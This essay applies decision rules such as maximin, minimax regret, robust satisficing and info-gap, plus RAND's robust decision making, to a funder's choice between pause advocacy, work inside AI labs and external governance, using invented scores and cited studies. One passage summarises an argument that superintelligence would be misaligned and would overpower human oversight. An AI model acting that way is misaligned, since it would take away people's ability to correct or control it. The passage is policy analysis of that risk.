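As before, *p* is the risk of catastrophe if nobody acts, *r* is the share of that risk a strategy removes, and *c* is the strategy's cost, here in points out of 100. The strategy's score is

100 − 100*p*(1 − *r*) − *c*.

A future with no risk and no cost scores 100. The table uses invented values and assumes that each strategy succeeds.

| Strategy | Share of risk removed | Cost | Score at 1% risk | Score at 20% risk | Score at 80% risk |
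|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advocacy | 30% | 3 | 96.3 | 83 | 41 |
| Inside steering | 40%, but 10% at the highest risk | 0 | 99.4 | 88 | 28 |
| External governance | 25% | 1 | 98.25 | 84 | 39 |

The three risk levels cover most of the range of published estimates. Inside steering does badly at 80% because a risk that high would probably mean that alignment is very hard or that competition leaves companies little room for caution, and employees can do little about either. For risks between the columns, suppose that inside steering removes 40% of any risk up to 50%, and 10% of any higher risk.

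Each column stands for a probability of catastrophe, so each score is already an expected value. Climate economists combine averages and rules similarly. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages each policy's results within a climate-economy model, then looks for the policy that holds up best across models.

Some options can be dropped before applying any rule. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend eliminating every dominated option. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Doing nothing scores 99, 80 and 20, and inside steering beats it in all three columns, so doing nothing can be dropped. None of the three strategies dominates another. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best method for choosing between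 them, only "reasonable" ones.

### Maximin

Let *V*(*A*, *F*) be the score of strategy *A* in future *F*, where each column counts as one future. Maximin, a rule developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the strategy with the highest worst score:

maximise, over *A*, the minimum over *F* of *V*(*A*, *F*).

The lowest scores are 41 for a pause, 28 for inside steering and 39 for governance, so maximin favours a pause.

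Maximin needs no probabilities, but it considers only the worst case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of two possible mistakes about a treaty that halts work towards superintelligence. Refusing to sign could end in human extinction. Signing needlessly would mean giving up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and perhaps falling behind countries that did not sign. Under maximin, these losses matter only if they make the worst case worse.

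Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban on advanced AI that scores 50, 50 and 46. Its lowest score is 46, so maximin now ranks the ban above the pause. The ban scores 5 points more than the pause if the risk is 80%, but 46.3 points less if it is 1%. A board that considers 80% very unlikely would find this ranking hard to accept, but maximin does not take that opinion into account.

Maximin also lets whoever states the highest risk strongly influence the choice. If the board considers no risk above 50%, inside steering has the best worst case of the original three strategies. If one member persuades the others to include a risk of 60%, the choice switches to a pause.

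### Minimax regret

A strategy's regret is its shortfall from the best available score in the same future:

*R*(*A*, *F*) = (the maximum over all strategies *B* of *V*(*B*, *F*)) − *V*(*A*, *F*).

The minimax regret rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Strategy | Regret at 1% risk | Regret at 20% risk | Regret at 80% risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advocacy | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
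| Inside steering | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| External governance | 1.15 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

External governance wins, although it isn't the best strategy in any column, because it is never more than 4 points behind the best.

Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts both kinds of error in the treaty example, a needless pause when the risk is low and a missed pause when it is high. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that maximin considers the worst outcome in absolute terms, whereas minimax regret compares each outcome with the best achievable in the same circumstances. If the risk is 80%, even the best strategy scores only 41, so minimax regret compares each strategy with 41 and excludes the unavoidable loss.

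The rule has an odd weakness: adding an option can change the ranking of the others. The ban that scores 50, 50 and 46 has a largest regret of 49.4, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But adding it raises the best available score at 80% from 41 to 46, which adds 5 points to every other strategy's regret there. The largest regret for governance rises from 4 to 7, while the largest for a pause stays at 5, so the choice moves from governance to a pause.

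The ban has this effect even if it also loses under maximin. If it scored 40, 40 and 46, its lowest score would be below the pause's 41, but adding it would still change the choice under the regret rule from governance to a pause.

In AI policy, people can dispute which options belong on the menu. A campaigner could make a pause look better by adding an extreme proposal that nobody intends to adopt. It is also unclear whether the menu should include options people have already passed up, as Halpern and Leung (2016) point out in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. Suppose a ban was achievable two years ago but is not now. A board that still measures its choices against the lost ban will favour a pause, while a board with the same options today that ignores the ban will favour governance.

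### Equal weighting

Another approach is to treat every listed future as equally likely and choose the strategy with the highest average score. With *n* futures, the rule is to maximise

(1/*n*) × the sum over *F* of *V*(*A*, *F*).

The Laplace criterion in decision theory treats every scenario as equally likely and selects the option with the highest average. The averages are 73.4 for a pause, 71.8 for work inside AI labs and 73.75 for external governance, so governance ranks first by 0.35.

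The climate study also uses average regret as an alternative to minimax regret. If the futures have equal weight, minimising average regret selects the strategy with the highest average score. This is because a strategy's average regret is the average of the best scores in each future minus the strategy's own average score, and the average of the best scores is the same for every strategy.

Equal weighting uses all the results in the table, but the outcome depends on which risk levels have a column. Adding a column for a 90% risk to the original three would make a pause the best choice on average. Adding columns for 10% and 30% to the original three would make inside steering the best. Neither change would reflect new evidence about AI. A board that weights the columns equally is therefore setting a probability when it decides which columns to include.

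### Robust satisficing

To satisfice is to accept a result that is good enough without insisting on the best. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea into economics, described people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one. Robust satisficing compares all the options together, and favours the one that is good enough in the most futures. If *T* is the lowest acceptable score, the rule is to maximise

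the number of futures *F* in which *V*(*A*, *F*) ≥ *T*.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice when maximising expected value may be self-deceptive because nobody knows the probabilities well enough.

The result depends on the threshold. If the board requires at least 40 points, a pause passes in all three columns and the other strategies pass in two. If it requires at least 85, inside steering passes in two and the others pass in one. At a threshold of 60, every strategy passes in two columns, so the rule doesn't favor any of them.

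No fixed threshold makes governance the sole winner. It ties with a pause at 35 and with inside steering at 83.5. Governance wins outright if the board defines "good enough" as a regret of no more than 4, because it meets that standard in every column. The earlier invented comparison, in which governance was the only robust choice, also used a relative standard for the high-risk case, requiring at least half of the best available gain. So the claim that governance is robust may depend on judging it against the alternatives, since a fixed standard can give a different answer.

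### Info-gap

Info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a strategy stops being good enough. The rule is to choose the strategy with the largest tolerable error *e*, where *e* is the largest number such that

*V*(*A*, *F*) ≥ *T* for every future *F* within *e* of the best estimate.

Suppose the best estimate of the risk is 20% and the board requires a score of at least 70. A pause meets this standard until the risk reaches 38.6%, so it can tolerate an error of 18.6 percentage points. Governance can tolerate an error of 18.7 points. Inside steering wins because it can tolerate an error of 30 points, up to a risk of 50%. If the board requires a score of only 40, a pause wins because it can tolerate an error of 61.4 points, compared with 58.7 for governance and 46.7 for inside steering.

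The main criticism is that the analysis only covers risks near the estimate. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap's model of robustness is a simple version of maximin, and that its inherently local focus makes it unsuitable for severe uncertainty. When the board requires 70 points, the rule selects inside steering regardless of its score of 28 at an 80% risk. No strategy reaches 70 at that risk, so they all count as failures, even though a pause scores 13 points more than inside steering.

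A defender can reply that people have to start from some estimate, and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be. That is reasonable for an engineer who has measured a beam and wants to allow for error. But people choosing between AI strategies often disagree about the estimate itself, so they may have no agreed starting point.

In the example, the starting estimate doesn't affect which strategy tolerates the most error, because only the risk varies and a higher risk always lowers the scores. But if *r* and *c* are uncertain too, someone has to choose a starting value for each and decide how an error in one compares with an error in another. Two boards could reach different decisions solely because they measured those errors on different scales.

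### Expected value over a set of probabilities

The rules above treat each column as a separate future. Another way to represent disagreement is to keep every probability that the evidence allows, calculate expected values under each, and then apply a rule to the results. If π is one such probability distribution over the futures, a strategy's expected value is

*E*<sub>π</sub>(*A*) = the sum over *F* of π(*F*) × *V*(*A*, *F*).

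*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) compares several rules of this kind. MaxMinEU is the rule of choosing the strategy with the highest minimum expected value across the set of probabilities. Each column of the invented table already gives expected values under one probability of catastrophe, so applying maximin to the columns is equivalent to applying MaxMinEU, and the result favours a pause.

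HurwiczEU takes a weighted average of each strategy's lowest and highest expected values. If *k* is the weight on the lowest, the rule is to maximise

*k* × (lowest expected value) + (1 − *k*) × (highest expected value).

A pause ranks first if *k* is above about 49%, governance if it is between 9% and 49%, and inside steering if it is below 9%. The result does not depend on the 20% column, where inside steering has an advantage.

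Other rules determine which choices are permissible. Under the Liberal rule, a strategy is permissible if it is best under at least one probability in the set. If the set contains only the three columns, this rule permits a pause and inside steering but not governance. If the set also includes weighted averages of the columns, governance becomes permissible because it is best under equal weights. Under the Maximal rule, a strategy is permissible unless some other strategy has a higher expected value under every probability, so all three are permissible even with only the three columns. The Conservative rule permits only a strategy that is best under every probability, and none of the three is.

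These rules either leave the board with two or three options or reject everything. The Maximal rule still usefully shows that the table doesn't rule out any of the strategies, so a board member who calls a strategy irrational must be relying on a further assumption.

### How the choice turns on cost and effectiveness

Changing one number in the table can matter more than changing the rule. If a pause subtracts 1 point instead of 3, it scores 98.3, 85 and 43. It then beats governance in every column, and its largest regret falls to 3, the lowest of the three strategies. If inside steering removes 30% of the risk in the highest-risk column instead of 10%, its score there rises from 28 to 44. It is then the best strategy in every column, so none of the disputed rules would favor another.

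The next table gives the point at which each rule switches to a pause or to inside steering, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Rule | A pause wins if its cost is below | Inside steering wins if its share of risk removed at 80% is above |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 5 points | 26% |
| Equal weighting | 2.7 points | 17% |
| Minimax regret | 2 points | 21% |

All three rules lead to choosing a pause if the loss from pausing is less than 2 points, and none does if the loss is more than 5. The choice of rule matters only in between. Likewise, all three lead to choosing inside steering if it removes more than 26% of the highest risk, and none does if it removes less than 17%.

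A board can therefore make progress without agreeing on a probability or a rule. It could commission research on what losses a pause would cause, or on whether employees keep their influence when safety would make their company lose its competitive position. If the answer falls outside the disputed range, the argument over these three rules no longer affects the decision.

### The dispute over robust satisficing

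Most of these rules reject the usual advice to make the best possible estimate and maximise expected value. The philosopher John Broome gives that advice for climate policy, though he accepts that the evidence doesn't determine a unique probability. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry behind robust methods is that a policy that is best under someone's estimate may do very badly under other probabilities the evidence also allows. In the invented table, a board that estimates the risk at 20% would choose inside steering, which is by far the worst choice if the risk is 80%.

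One worry about several rules for sets of probabilities is that they let one or two of the probabilities decide the result. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set to a committee in which each member holds one probability. MaxMinEU uses only the most pessimistic member's estimate for each strategy, HurwiczEU uses only the most pessimistic and most optimistic estimates, and the Liberal rule lets any one member make a strategy permissible. Robust satisficing takes account of how many members find each strategy acceptable, which seems a better use of the committee.

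Preferring strategies that are acceptable under more of the probabilities raises a problem, however, because someone has to decide how much each probability counts. If those weights are themselves probabilities, they combine the estimates into one. For instance, giving equal weight to risks of 1%, 20% and 80% yields an overall risk of 33.7%. A board that accepts this figure now has an agreed probability and could use it to maximise expected value.

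Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a solution. The weights would be probabilities only if exactly one committee member were right. But incomplete evidence may not support any exact probability, and then the best response is an imprecise belief represented by the whole committee. In that case, the weights measure how much of the committee supports a strategy, not how likely each member is to be correct.

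They are unsure how persuasive this is. Writers on deep uncertainty often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when the rule counts futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. In the AI case, the reply may work for the overall risk, since there is no record from which to calculate a correct figure. It works less well for *r*. Inside steering either would or wouldn't remove much of the danger in a given situation, so weighing those two possibilities looks like assigning them probabilities.

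Satisficing also has an exact link to equal weighting, which the operations researchers Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta noted in 1972. If an acceptable result scores 1, an unacceptable one scores 0, and all futures are equally likely, the strategy with the highest average score is the one that is acceptable most often. With a threshold of 40, the pause's 41 points at an 80% risk become a 1 and governance's 39 become a 0. That 2-point difference determines the choice, while inside steering's 5-point lead over a pause at a 20% risk has no effect.

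Supporters of expected value can make the same reply to maximin. On these numbers, a pause has a higher expected value than governance when the risk is above 40%, so anyone who uses maximin to choose a pause over governance acts like someone who maximises expected value and puts the risk above 40%. They may not believe the risk is that high, but if they would reject that figure on reflection, they should explain why the worst case deserves so much influence.

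### Whether good enough is a better test than best

Even if counting probabilities is legitimate, one could count how often each strategy is *best*, a rule the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in 1966 as the domain criterion. If each column has equal weight, inside steering ranks first because it is best in two of the three.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this criterion to an election in which each voter supports one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose there are ten equally weighted probabilities, and work inside labs is best under six while a pause is best under four. If someone divides work inside labs into alignment research and influence over company policy, each may be best under three. A pause then wins with four, although nothing about the pause has changed.

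Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. Splitting inside steering into two options would then not help the pause, because both could receive six votes. This matters because "inside steering" covers many jobs and "pause advocacy" covers several kinds of pause, so analysts can divide the options in many ways.

The protection works only if the threshold is fixed. Many studies in this field define an acceptable strategy as one with low regret, so adding an option can make a winning strategy lose. With a regret limit of 5, governance and a pause both pass in all three columns. Once the ban is added, governance passes in only two columns, so the pause wins alone. With a fixed requirement of 40 points, the ban ties with the pause, but adding it doesn't make the pause lose or either of the other strategies win.

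Robert Lempert and colleagues, who developed the best-known robust planning method, defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that adding an option shouldn't change how the existing options rank. They also argue that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, no choice would have caused regret, but it would still be catastrophic.

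This is a good argument for using a fixed threshold to define a catastrophe, but a weaker one for using it to decide what to do. If no available strategy could prevent a disaster, its badness gives no reason to prefer one strategy over another. Regret is useful because it measures the part of the result that the choice can change.

Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion. Approval voting may be better than choosing the most frequent winner, but another voting method that needs no threshold may be better than both. There is also little evidence that robust satisficing improves long-term decisions, because its methods are too new for anyone to have seen how such decisions turn out decades later. The case for it therefore rests mainly on whether its principles seem right.

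### Which objections matter here

The most serious objection is that the results depend on which futures go into the table. In the invented table, a pause always reduces the risk. A fourth future could be added in which the risk is again 80%, but a pause lets a careless developer take the lead and raises the danger by a tenth. The pause then scores 9, while inside steering still scores 28 and governance 39. With this future included, maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting all favour governance. Someone who left it out because it seemed unlikely would be making a probability judgment that none of the rules would reveal.

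Manski acknowledges that decision theory covers only the possibilities somebody has listed, and he says researchers should include every possibility that credible theory and evidence allow. Applied to AI, this means a board shouldn't leave out the failure of a pause, or of efforts to steer labs from inside, merely because most of its members doubt it would happen. But the board can't include everything imaginable, because then the most far-fetched disaster on the list will determine the maximin choice.

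The choice under minimax regret can also depend on which other options are listed, which matters because campaigners and companies both have reasons to propose extreme alternatives. A board that uses this rule can limit the problem by listing only options it could realistically help bring about, then checking whether its choice changes when it removes each option it does not intend to choose. If the choice changes, the board should say so and not present the result as a clear recommendation.

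The argument about hidden probabilities matters less to a divided board than to a single person, who can state a probability and maximise expected value. If the board's members can agree on an acceptable loss or a largest tolerable regret, a rule based on that may be fairer than using an average probability that some of them reject. They should still work out what probability their choice implies, since a member may withdraw support after learning that the choice only makes sense if the risk is above, say, 40%.

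The criticism of info-gap is nearly decisive for the overall choice, because the estimates are so far apart that no small range around any one of them covers the disagreement. The method may still help with a narrower question, such as how far a company could misjudge its lead before a plan to use that lead for safety work failed.

Minimax regret is a sensible starting point for choosing between the three strategies if the list of options is realistic, because it counts the losses from both needless caution and too little caution. It also tends to favour dividing resources over putting everything into one option. In this example, the largest regret is 4 for governance and 5 for a pause, but the inputs are guesses, so the difference gives governance only a slight advantage and doesn't settle the choice.

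A board also has to avoid choosing a rule because it gives the answer members want. Manski warns about analysts who select assumptions to reach the conclusion they want, and anyone who has seen the invented table can find a respectable rule that favours any of the three strategies. The members could prevent this by agreeing on the rule, the threshold and the list of futures before anyone calculates the scores. They would then have to explain any later change to colleagues who knew what the original rule recommended.

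## Testing portfolios across many futures

The three-column table comparing the decision rules leaves out most possible futures. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, uses a computer to test plans in hundreds or thousands of futures and find out when they fail. It can test plans that combine approaches as easily as plans that use only one, so it suits a foundation dividing its money among pause advocacy, work inside AI labs and external governance.

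### How robust decision making works

To rank plans by expected value, people must first agree on probabilities. Mengesha argues that under deep uncertainty, starting this way leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when the future turns out differently. In robust decision making, people start with the plans and investigate what would have to be true for each to fail. They can do this together while still disagreeing about the probabilities.

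The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet took weeks to arrive, and everyone knew which forces would fight. Sceptics challenged the modellers to predict what would happen. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. Lempert and colleagues later concluded that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, since a model too crude to predict a war might still help a commander decide which ships to send.

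An analysis has five steps, and the participants often go back and repeat some of them:

1. Frame the decision. The participants list the uncertainties they can't control, the actions they can take, the results they care about, and the relationships that connect actions to results.
2. Run each strategy through many futures. A future is one combination of values for everything uncertain, such as a three-month lead, hard alignment and a hostile China. Analysts choose combinations that cover the plausible range, without claiming that they are equally likely.
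3. Find the conditions under which each strategy fails. Lempert and colleagues call this scenario discovery.
4. Compare the trade-offs. Analysts work out how likely the damaging conditions would have to be before a different strategy became the better choice.
5. Revise the strategies to deal with the failures, and test them again.

In scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a short description that fits most of the futures where a strategy fails and few where it succeeds. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts away a thin slice that contains few failures. Suppose a strategy fails in 100 of 1,000 futures, and the description "a short lead and hard alignment" fits 90 futures, of which 72 are failures. Its coverage is 72%, because it includes 72 of the 100 failures, and its density is 80%, because 72 of the 90 futures it fits are failures. Adding a condition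 usually raises density but lowers coverage, and a long list of conditions is hard to use in a meeting.

Traditional scenario planning relies on people to imagine a few striking futures. Scenario discovery derives its scenarios from the test results, so they are necessarily relevant to the decision. However, they can include only uncertainties that someone put in the model.

### A completed study of climate policy

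In an early application, published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise low-carbon technology. They compared doing nothing, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax rose every year but dropped back in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the new technology had clearly succeeded or failed in the market.

The model simulated many producers choosing between energy technologies, with imperfect information about what each would cost. It had 30 uncertain inputs, including how fast producers learned from one another and how much damage climate change would do. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous 50 years, then used an algorithm to pick a varied set. Mid-21st-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten across the resulting 1,611 futures.

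They measured each policy's regret in lost world economic output. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two policies. The tax alone did best if climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination fell only slightly behind where the tax did best, while the tax fell much further behind elsewhere. They then used a computer to search inputs they had not yet examined for a future that would overturn this conclusion, and found none.

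Public agencies have used the method too. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states, began exploring such techniques for the Colorado River in 2012, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The river's users have conflicting priorities, and nobody can say how likely a given level of future streamflow is. The Bureau's study helped states that compete for the water agree on where their supply was vulnerable, which makes it a more useful precedent for a divided board than a study by two academics.

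Analysts can vary the relationships in a model as well as its numbers. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* does this with 100 model structures from published research.

Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that didn't fit 50 years of data, but AI strategists have no such record to test a model against. Climate economists could also choose from a large literature of competing models, while very few published models connect a campaign or a safety team to the risk of AI catastrophe.

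### What researchers have done for AI

Proposals to use these methods for AI go back at least to 2022, when a researcher recommended them in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Berlin. In a later article, the same researcher sketched a model of governments, companies and the public, and suggested testing policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. The researcher told a reader that nobody had yet used decision-making under deep uncertainty for this purpose.

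The 2026 proposal *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes the same gap and explains the method with the board game Othello. A player could ask experts for the most likely sequence of moves and plan the whole game around it, but the plan becomes useless as soon as the opponent does something else. The player could instead test a simple strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, in a few billion games and learn that it tends to fail near the end. The proposal calls for a shared, open-source model that think tanks could adapt, though its author worries that they may not have time to use it.

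Other researchers have recommended the method for parts of the problem. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using it to decide which emergency capabilities a government should build, giving priority to those that are valuable in many futures or protect cheaply against the worst ones. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and values it for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction.

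Regulation gives companies a reason to develop better risk models, but little guidance on how. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which followed a workshop of 22 experts, points out that European and Californian rules call for frontier developers to assess systemic risks but leave most of the method undefined. It also finds that existing risk modelling methods are of limited use for frontier AI.

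Some governments and think tanks have produced scenarios without this kind of test. The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030 describe possible futures in prose, so that officials can discuss how a policy would fare in each. *AI scenarios for EU policymakers* sets out five futures, from slow progress to an intelligence explosion, and its developers say they are building a quantitative model and a dashboard. Five futures can broaden a discussion, but they are too few for an algorithm to identify which combinations of conditions make a policy fail.

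RAND itself has published a strategy with a similar aim. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and should keep its leaders' options open. They present this as an alternative both to winning the race and to slowing it down. A good test would include options like this one as well as the three strategies compared here.

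Framing a decision is useful even without a simulation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from August 2026, examines a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper breaks the book's argument into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. The case for the treaty also requires that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. The paper finds that the book argues for these two points far less fully.

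The paper considers both choices reversible, since a country could leave the treaty and resume development, or refuse at first and sign later. But a country can sign later only if the catastrophe hasn't happened, so refusing is harder to undo. The paper also lists what this framing leaves out, including disasters caused by less capable AI, actions a country could take alone, and new training methods that might produce safer systems. Someone who tested only "sign" and "don't sign", even in thousands of futures, would not find out if acting alone or using new training methods was better.

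### The closest quantitative work

A few studies test AI policies against a range of assumptions. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate scenarios at scale. This makes it easy to produce many futures, but a language model's evaluation of a scenario is weaker evidence than a calculated result, because nobody can inspect the relationships behind the evaluation.

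*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses a firm that learns about a new technology both by using it and by waiting. It proves that an adaptive speed limit, one that changes as evidence arrives, is robust to differences in how the firm learns and in its risk preferences. The paper argues that, in hindsight, the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature, because later systems caused no significant harm and researchers learned a great deal from building them.

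*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is the study closest to the question of a pause. It examines whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe at about 1% and to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year. The main unknown is how productive safety research is, and a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out.

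Gan takes many of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. Without any safety research, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the danger would have to be halved nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research needs about three months for each halving, or 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay the company has 30. Safety research therefore has to be at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30) for any policy to meet the cap with no more than a year's delay.

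One policy that comes close to this minimum has the company first spend all its computing power on safety, then resume development at the original pace. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a pace that would have taken half the company's computers takes only an eighth of them after a year's delay, and the company can use the rest for safety. The policy requires productivity at most 21% above the theoretical minimum. At that level, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

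This supports a pause that a company uses for research, but only inside the scenario. The model treats competitors as a fixed deadline and omits the politics of getting a pause adopted. It compares rules for a company's computing power, so a funder can't use it to decide how to divide money between a campaign and a safety team.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full application of robust decision making to the choice between pause advocacy, work inside AI labs and external governance. A model with only four futures can still show how the reasoning works and which assumptions matter most.

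### Five portfolios in four futures

All the numbers in this model are invented. The risk of catastrophe is 50% if nobody acts. With all the available effort behind it, work inside AI labs removes either half of that risk or none of it. Pause advocacy with the same effort removes either 60% or nothing, because the campaign may fail to bring about a pause. External governance with the same effort always removes 20%. A strategy that gets half of the effort has half of its full effect, and each strategy reduces whatever risk the others leave. If a pause happens, it has a downside of 2 points out of 100, multiplied by the share of effort behind pause advocacy.

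Let *i*, *p* and *g* be the shares of effort that go to inside steering, pause advocacy and governance. Let *I* be 1 if inside steering works and 0 if it doesn't, and let *P* be the same for a pause. The number of points lost is then

50 × (1 − 0.5*iI*) × (1 − 0.6*pP*) × (1 − 0.2*g*) + 2*pP*.

Suppose only a pause works. Putting all the effort into pause advocacy then loses 50 × 0.4 + 2 = 22 points, which is the best available result. Splitting the effort equally between pause advocacy and inside steering loses 50 × 0.7 + 1 = 36 points. Its regret is 14 points, the difference between its result and the best one in that future. The table gives the regret of five portfolios in all four cases.

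| Portfolio | Both work | Only inside steering works | Only a pause works | Neither works | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advocacy only | 0 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Inside steering only | 3 | 0 | 28 | 10 | 28 |
| External governance only | 18 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Half pause advocacy, half inside steering | 5.25 | 12.5 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Equal thirds | 9.8 | 13.9 | 16 | 6.7 | 16 |

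The half-and-half mix has the lowest maximum regret, although it is not the best option in any of the four cases. It never falls far behind the best option, whereas each single strategy does very badly in at least one case. Moving slightly more effort to pause advocacy, for a split of 53% to 47%, lowers the maximum regret a little further, to 13.2.

The mix does worse if the board can agree on probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that inside steering works and *w* the chance that a pause does. The expected loss is 50 − 25*q* points for inside steering, 50 − 28*w* for pause advocacy and 40 for governance. Governance is the best single strategy if *q* is below 40% and *w* is below about 36%. Otherwise, inside steering is best if 25*q* is larger than 28*w*, and pause advocacy is best if it is smaller.

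The half-and-half mix is never better on average than both of its parts, whatever the values of *q* and *w*. For instance, someone who puts *q* at 60% and *w* at 20%, and thinks the two are independent, expects to lose 35 points with inside steering alone and about 40 with the mix. Choosing the mix would add about five points to that person's expected loss but avoid a large regret. A board that can't agree on *q* and *w* may still find this trade-off reasonable.

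### Adding conflict and a lower risk

The table assumes that a campaign for a pause doesn't change how effective people inside AI companies are. Critics of calls to resign doubt this, so the next test halves the yield of inside steering in both mixes. The last column returns to the original assumptions but lowers the initial risk from 50% to 2%.

| Portfolio | Largest regret at 50% risk | Same, if campaigning halves the yield of inside steering | Largest regret at 2% risk |
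|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advocacy only | 25 | 25 | 1.8 |
| Inside steering only | 28 | 28 | 0.4 |
| External governance only | 18 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Half pause advocacy, half inside steering | 14 | 18.75 | 1.05 |
| Equal thirds | 16 | 17.8 | 0.9 |

With this much conflict, the half-and-half mix does worse than both equal thirds and governance alone, though the differences are small. The half-and-half mix is best if campaigning reduces the yield of inside steering by less than 29%, equal thirds is best if the reduction is between 29% and 53%, and governance alone is best above that. The evidence on conflict doesn't establish the true figure, so a funder who likes the half-and-half mix has good reason to find out before committing money for several years.

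At a 2% risk, every regret is under 2 points. If the board includes both levels of risk, the high-risk cases therefore set every portfolio's largest regret and decide the result. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might object that their estimate has no influence. But the half-and-half mix has a regret of at most 1.05 points if they are right, while inside steering alone could have a regret of 28 points if the risk is really 50%.

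This reply is reasonable if the board considers a 50% risk possible, but a much lower risk is enough to support the same choice. Without conflict, the half-and-half mix has the lowest maximum regret of the five portfolios at any risk above about 6%. Adding an even split between inside steering and governance to the list raises the threshold to 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 80% could therefore agree on the same portfolio.

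### Finding the conditions that defeat each portfolio

Scenario discovery is easy to do by hand here because there are only 16 futures, which combine the four cases with two levels of risk, with or without conflict. Suppose a portfolio fails if its regret is more than 15 points. No portfolio fails at a 2% risk. The failures at a 50% risk are as follows.

| Portfolio | Conditions under which it fails at 50% risk |
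|---|---|
| Pause advocacy only | Inside steering works and the campaign does not win a pause |
| Inside steering only | A pause works and inside steering does not |
| External governance only | A pause works, whether or not inside steering does |
| Half pause advocacy, half inside steering | Inside steering works, the campaign does not win a pause, and campaigning halves the yield of inside steering |
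| Equal thirds | The same conditions that defeat the half-and-half mix, or a pause works and inside steering does not |

The half-and-half mix fails in only one of the 16 futures. The description "inside steering works and there is no pause" fits four futures, including the one failure, so its coverage is 100% but its density is only 25%. Adding "campaigning halves the yield of inside steering" raises the density to 50%, and also adding "the risk is 50%" raises it to 100%.

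The half-and-half mix stays within the 15-point limit as long as campaigning reduces the yield of inside steering by no more than a fifth. A funder could therefore support campaigns that don't ask alignment researchers to quit, or pay for a survey of whether those researchers are leaving. By the same analysis, a funder who supports only governance would mainly need to watch whether a pause is becoming achievable.

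Like the rules in the previous section, these results depend on how failure is defined. If the limit is a regret of 10 points, every portfolio fails somewhere, and the half-and-half mix fails whenever only one of its two strategies works. If the limit is instead an absolute loss of 40 points, governance alone passes in every case, while the half-and-half mix loses 50 points if neither of its strategies works. A board that most fears the case where everything else fails would put more into governance than it would based on the regret table alone.

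### What the model cannot show

The most important case in the table, where a pause works and inside steering does not, may also be the least plausible. In this case the half-and-half mix has its largest regret and inside steering does worst. Gan emphasises that extra time reduces the danger only if safety research makes progress, and much of that research happens inside AI companies. If a pause can't work when the companies' research fails, this case should not be in the table. Inside steering alone would then have the lowest maximum regret, at 10 points, compared with 12.5 for the half-and-half mix.

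The case is still possible if outside researchers make the progress, or if safety teams do good research that their companies would ignore during a race. A board would have to decide whether it believes either of these before using the table, and that decision would matter more than adding thousands of futures.

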